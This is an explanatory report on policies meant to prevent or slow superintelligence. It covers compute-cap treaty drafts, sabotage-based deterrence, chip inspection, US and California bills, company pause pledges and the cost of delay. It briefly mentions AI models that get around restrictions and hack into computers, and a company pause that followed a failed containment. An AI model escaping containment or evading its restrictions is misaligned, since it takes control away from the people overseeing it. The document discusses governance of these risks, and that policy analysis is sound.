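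These surveys deserve limited weight. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it, and the answers depend strongly on the wording. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two conditions are nearly the same, so a difference of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. All these rounds also took place before AI did much research. They are better evidence of disagreement among experts about the transition than of how long it will take.

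## What laws, agreements and company pauses have achieved so far

As of December 2026, no treaty or American law caps how capable an AI may become. Campaigners and researchers have drafted detailed limits meant to prevent superintelligence, and members of the US Congress have written several bills. Such limits might have to take effect soon, because some forecasters expect fully automated AI research within a year or two.

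### From open letters to a draft treaty

In 2023, more than a thousand scientists and industry figures, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Bernie Sanders. The companies did not pause, governments did not impose one, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

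The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The Statement does not specify how the ban would work, so people who disagree about what developers would have to stop doing, or who would check, can all sign it.

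Draft treaties have proposed limits on the computing power used to train AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, among other measures.

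The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that other powerful states could join later. Because neither trusts the other, each could also use its own intelligence services to check compliance. Member states would find the existing AI chips, move large groups of them into monitored buildings and let inspectors in. People could keep using today's models. The agreement would ban research towards more capable general AI but exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

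Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only when conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. That might require years of success in alignment research, good controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build more advanced AI. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

They also admit that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. On the risk of abuse, they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it.

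The draft treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate much of AI research, which has become less realistic since 2025. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of this research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. A treaty signed now would probably need rules on running models that the draft doesn't contain.

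### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to stop a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They assume that no major power would let a rival dominate it by building a superintelligence. If one state saw another getting close, it could sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. This threat should deter every state from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

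The scheme doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign an agreement, and data centres are large, fragile targets. But its trigger is less clear than that of nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack, an event that is hard to mistake for anything else. Under this scheme, a government would act when a rival's research project got too close to a threshold that nobody has defined. It might strike too early, or discover too late that the rival's AI had already begun to improve itself rapidly.

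Sabotage might also be hard to stop once it began. Keep The Future Human argues that such attacks would end only when every side had lost the ability to race or the ability to attack. Each government would believe its survival was at stake, so the likely result is a catastrophic war. Deterrence could still give governments time to reach an agreement, and a state that expects sabotage has a stronger reason to accept inspectors. But deterrence is a poor substitute for an agreement because a single misjudgement could make it fail.

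### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to verify, because a large training run needs thousands of them. The table shows roughly what a secret 100-day run would require using Nvidia's H100 chips, if each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, costs about $31,000 and draws 700 watts.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed | Cost of chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
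| 10²² | 2 or 3 | $70,000 | 1.6 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | 230 | $7 million | 160 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ | 23,000 | $720 million | 16 megawatts |

Inspectors with access to sales and electricity records would have a good chance of finding the largest training runs. But the hardware for a run just above the proposed ban's threshold could fit in one room. One such violation might not matter much, since by 2025 developers had already trained stronger models with several times as much computing. It would matter if better algorithms made 10²⁴ operations enough to train something dangerous.

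Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. In December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, faced angry questions in Congress about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known about the diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips sent to Megaspeed. If the manufacturer can lose track of its own chips, a treaty that relied on sales records would have gaps. Scher and colleagues therefore don't rely on sales records alone. They also reject voluntary registration, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

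Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think this would require physical access at first, because methods for checking a chip remotely are immature and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's software. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might later make most visits unnecessary. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a model from running one. That has become harder as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, in which much of the computing goes into running the model to produce answers for scoring.

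Research on algorithms is the hardest to check, because a researcher can work on an idea with a notebook and a few chips. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for some optimism. First, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Second, a new algorithm has to run on a computer somewhere, so if inspectors allowed only approved methods in medium-sized runs, an unfamiliar one would be evidence of secret research.

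Each check has a gap. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval, and much early research happens at that scale. AI agents that do research can't be usefully interviewed, although a large group of them would need enough chips to attract attention.

Even perfect inspection can only detect a violation, and a government could still expel the inspectors and restart training with the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more to react. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

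### The American bills

The broadest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

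The bill's definition of superintelligence appears to have changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. An AI that only matches people is an AGI, so this version would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. According to Fortune, the later bill applies to AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

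The introduced bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits, and that nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to the sponsors' own press release, today's models can do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

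That reading seems right. It is the bill's main strength as a means of prevention, because inspectors can test whether a model speeds up AI research, while people may not recognise a superintelligence until after it exists. It is also a large political weakness, because companies would have to withdraw products that people use every day. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and can imagine a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

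In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. He has not settled how it would work. When an interviewer asked, he pointed to the broader act. Reason notes that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

The effect of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend on how the term was defined. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies count any contribution by AI to better models, while others count only fully autonomous work. A ban using the first definition would forbid what every leading company does now. A company could probably evade a ban using the second by having a person approve each new model, even if AI had done nearly all the work.

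The SAFE AI Act would instead limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 that proposed safety rules for advanced AI, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three serious bills on frontier AI, and the first to address recursive self-improvement directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain level of human oversight, so the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

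A speed limit postpones superintelligence without forbidding it. If superintelligence were five steps beyond AGI, a limit of half a step a year would give people ten years to prepare. The limit would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game, and existing measures are disputed.

The draft's biggest problem is delay. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. According to METR's figures, the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double five times before those measures took effect, from one working week to 32 working weeks.

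The other two serious bills do less to limit capability. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, though it would also let the government block dangerous models. None of these bills is law. None of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which may help, but bills that have not passed by then will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

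The executive branch has moved faster. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, but Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise his administration's current approach to releasing models. A White House group has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. These measures cover safety and release, so a company can still train a more capable model and use it internally.

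California may go further. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December 2026. The bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would cap the percentage of their computing power they could use for that research, and make them wait a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), have advised one of its co-sponsors.

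The waiting period would lengthen each round of AI improving AI. In Burtsev's model, if each six-month round could multiply the effects of an improvement by 1.5, adding a three-month wait to each round would cut their maximum yearly growth from 2.25-fold to about 1.7-fold. The cap on computing is weaker than it looks, because a company that doubled its total computing power could also double the amount it used for research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill could eventually bring absolute limits on capability too, and that the government would decide how those limits change. Another new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

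### Europe and China

The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since 2024. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is ten times the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. These duties may make advanced AI safer or more expensive to build, but the law does not limit how much computation developers can use to train a model.

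China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, alongside a plan that supports both safety and wide access to the technology. Such an organisation could one day host an agreement on limits, but countries can want to cooperate on AI without wanting to stop it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither China nor the United States was worried enough to accept a halt.

Some researchers think the United States needn't wait for China before limiting its own AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. This is a good reason to expect a Chinese company to take longer to overtake a paused American one, but a weaker reason to expect that it never would, since Chinese companies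 also have their own researchers and chips.

### Promises to slow down if others do

Several company leaders have said they would accept slower AI development if others also slowed down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. In February Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor ..." to slow down on a similar condition.

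That same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' dangers. The company said the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful competitors kept going and set the pace. This reasoning is plausible, but any company near the front of the field could use it, even a careless one.

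A company that makes a conditional promise to pause gives up nothing until somebody arranges for the condition to be met. Its preferences still matter, because they determine how confident it must be in its rivals before it should pause. Suppose it values the outcome at 3 if everyone pauses, 2 if it races while everyone else pauses, 1 if it races and at least one rival does too, and 0 if it pauses while any rival races. It should then pause if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all its rivals will. If it has nine rivals acting independently, it needs to be about 93% confident in each.

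With these invented numbers, every company would be content to pause but might still race, only because it couldn't be sure the others would pause too. Inspections would solve most of that problem. If a company valued winning the race at 4 instead of 2, inspections would help only if governments also punished cheating.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fortune reports that in September several company leaders joined a public call to slow down, while their companies kept working on AI that improves itself.

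The pauses companies have made so far have been short. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted less than two weeks and came after its own containment failed. That pause shows that a leading company can stop for a safety problem when it expects to restart soon, but not that it would stay stopped for years.

Companies have also tried to shape the laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary agreements would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The groups have the stronger argument, since voluntary promises have held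 back so little.

### Nuclear arms, germ weapons and cloning

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably deserves some of the credit, along with American alliances and pressure. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few organisations can produce either and inspectors can look for the production sites.

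But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and four others later acquired or kept them outside it. If even one superintelligence would be too many, a similar record would count as failure. The computing needed for a given AI ability may also fall by two-thirds each year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. And companies earn billions from the same chips and models that might lead to superintelligence, whereas nuclear warheads have no commercial market.

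Biological weapons are a closer match for research on algorithms, since small laboratories can do the work and much of it looks like ordinary medical research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Most other countries seem to have complied, perhaps because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the side that uses them. Countries would be much more tempted to break an AI agreement without inspections than they were to break this one.

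Human cloning is the best example of restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Many countries ban the practice, although the United Nations has agreed only on a non-binding declaration. People largely left the technology alone although it was within reach, which is evidence against the view that anything possible will happen.

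Cloning a person, however, brings little profit and no military advantage, so a country that allowed it would not put pressure on its neighbours to follow. Most people also find it repugnant. Even under these favourable conditions, the restraint on altering human embryos failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, which discouraged imitators but came too late to prevent the births.

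These precedents suggest that limits can work on technologies that few powerful people want, and can slow the spread of those that states do want. In none of these cases did every country forgo a technology as profitable and as useful to armies as AI. However, the makers of superintelligence would share an interest in not losing control of it, which favours restraint.

### The cost of waiting

The main argument against prevention is that superintelligence could do enormous good. After the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was first announced, ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower living costs. Amodei (2026) also makes the medical case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalling that he moved from biology into AI because he expected it to become the best way to find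 treatments.

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it existed, but might instead kill everyone. By a rough calculation that counts only people alive now, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would need to reduce it by more than 7.5 points.

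Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%. By this calculation, if waiting could remove that risk entirely, a delay of about 13 years would be justified. A 30-year pause would have to remove a risk of more than 22% to be justified. Someone who accepts these assumptions and thinks the danger is small should therefore oppose a long pause.

The assumptions strongly favour moving fast. No superintelligence could prevent every death at once, since new treatments need trials, factories and people to deliver them. If it prevented a tenth of deaths at first, the required reduction in risk would also fall to a tenth, or 0.075 points for the first year. Many benefits might also come without superintelligence. For example, the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow new specialised systems, possibly including ones for designing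 drugs.

Counting future generations changes the result far more. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the future could hold so many people that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His argument assumes that people who might exist count as much as people who do. Many philosophers reject that assumption, and a parent whose child has an incurable disease could reasonably reject it too.

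Both calculations assume that delay makes superintelligence safer. Amodei argues that AI's risks depend on how developers build it and how societies govern it. That supports a pause if researchers use the time to learn how to control more capable systems. It counts against a pause that only careful developers observe, because less careful ones would then decide how the first superintelligence is built.
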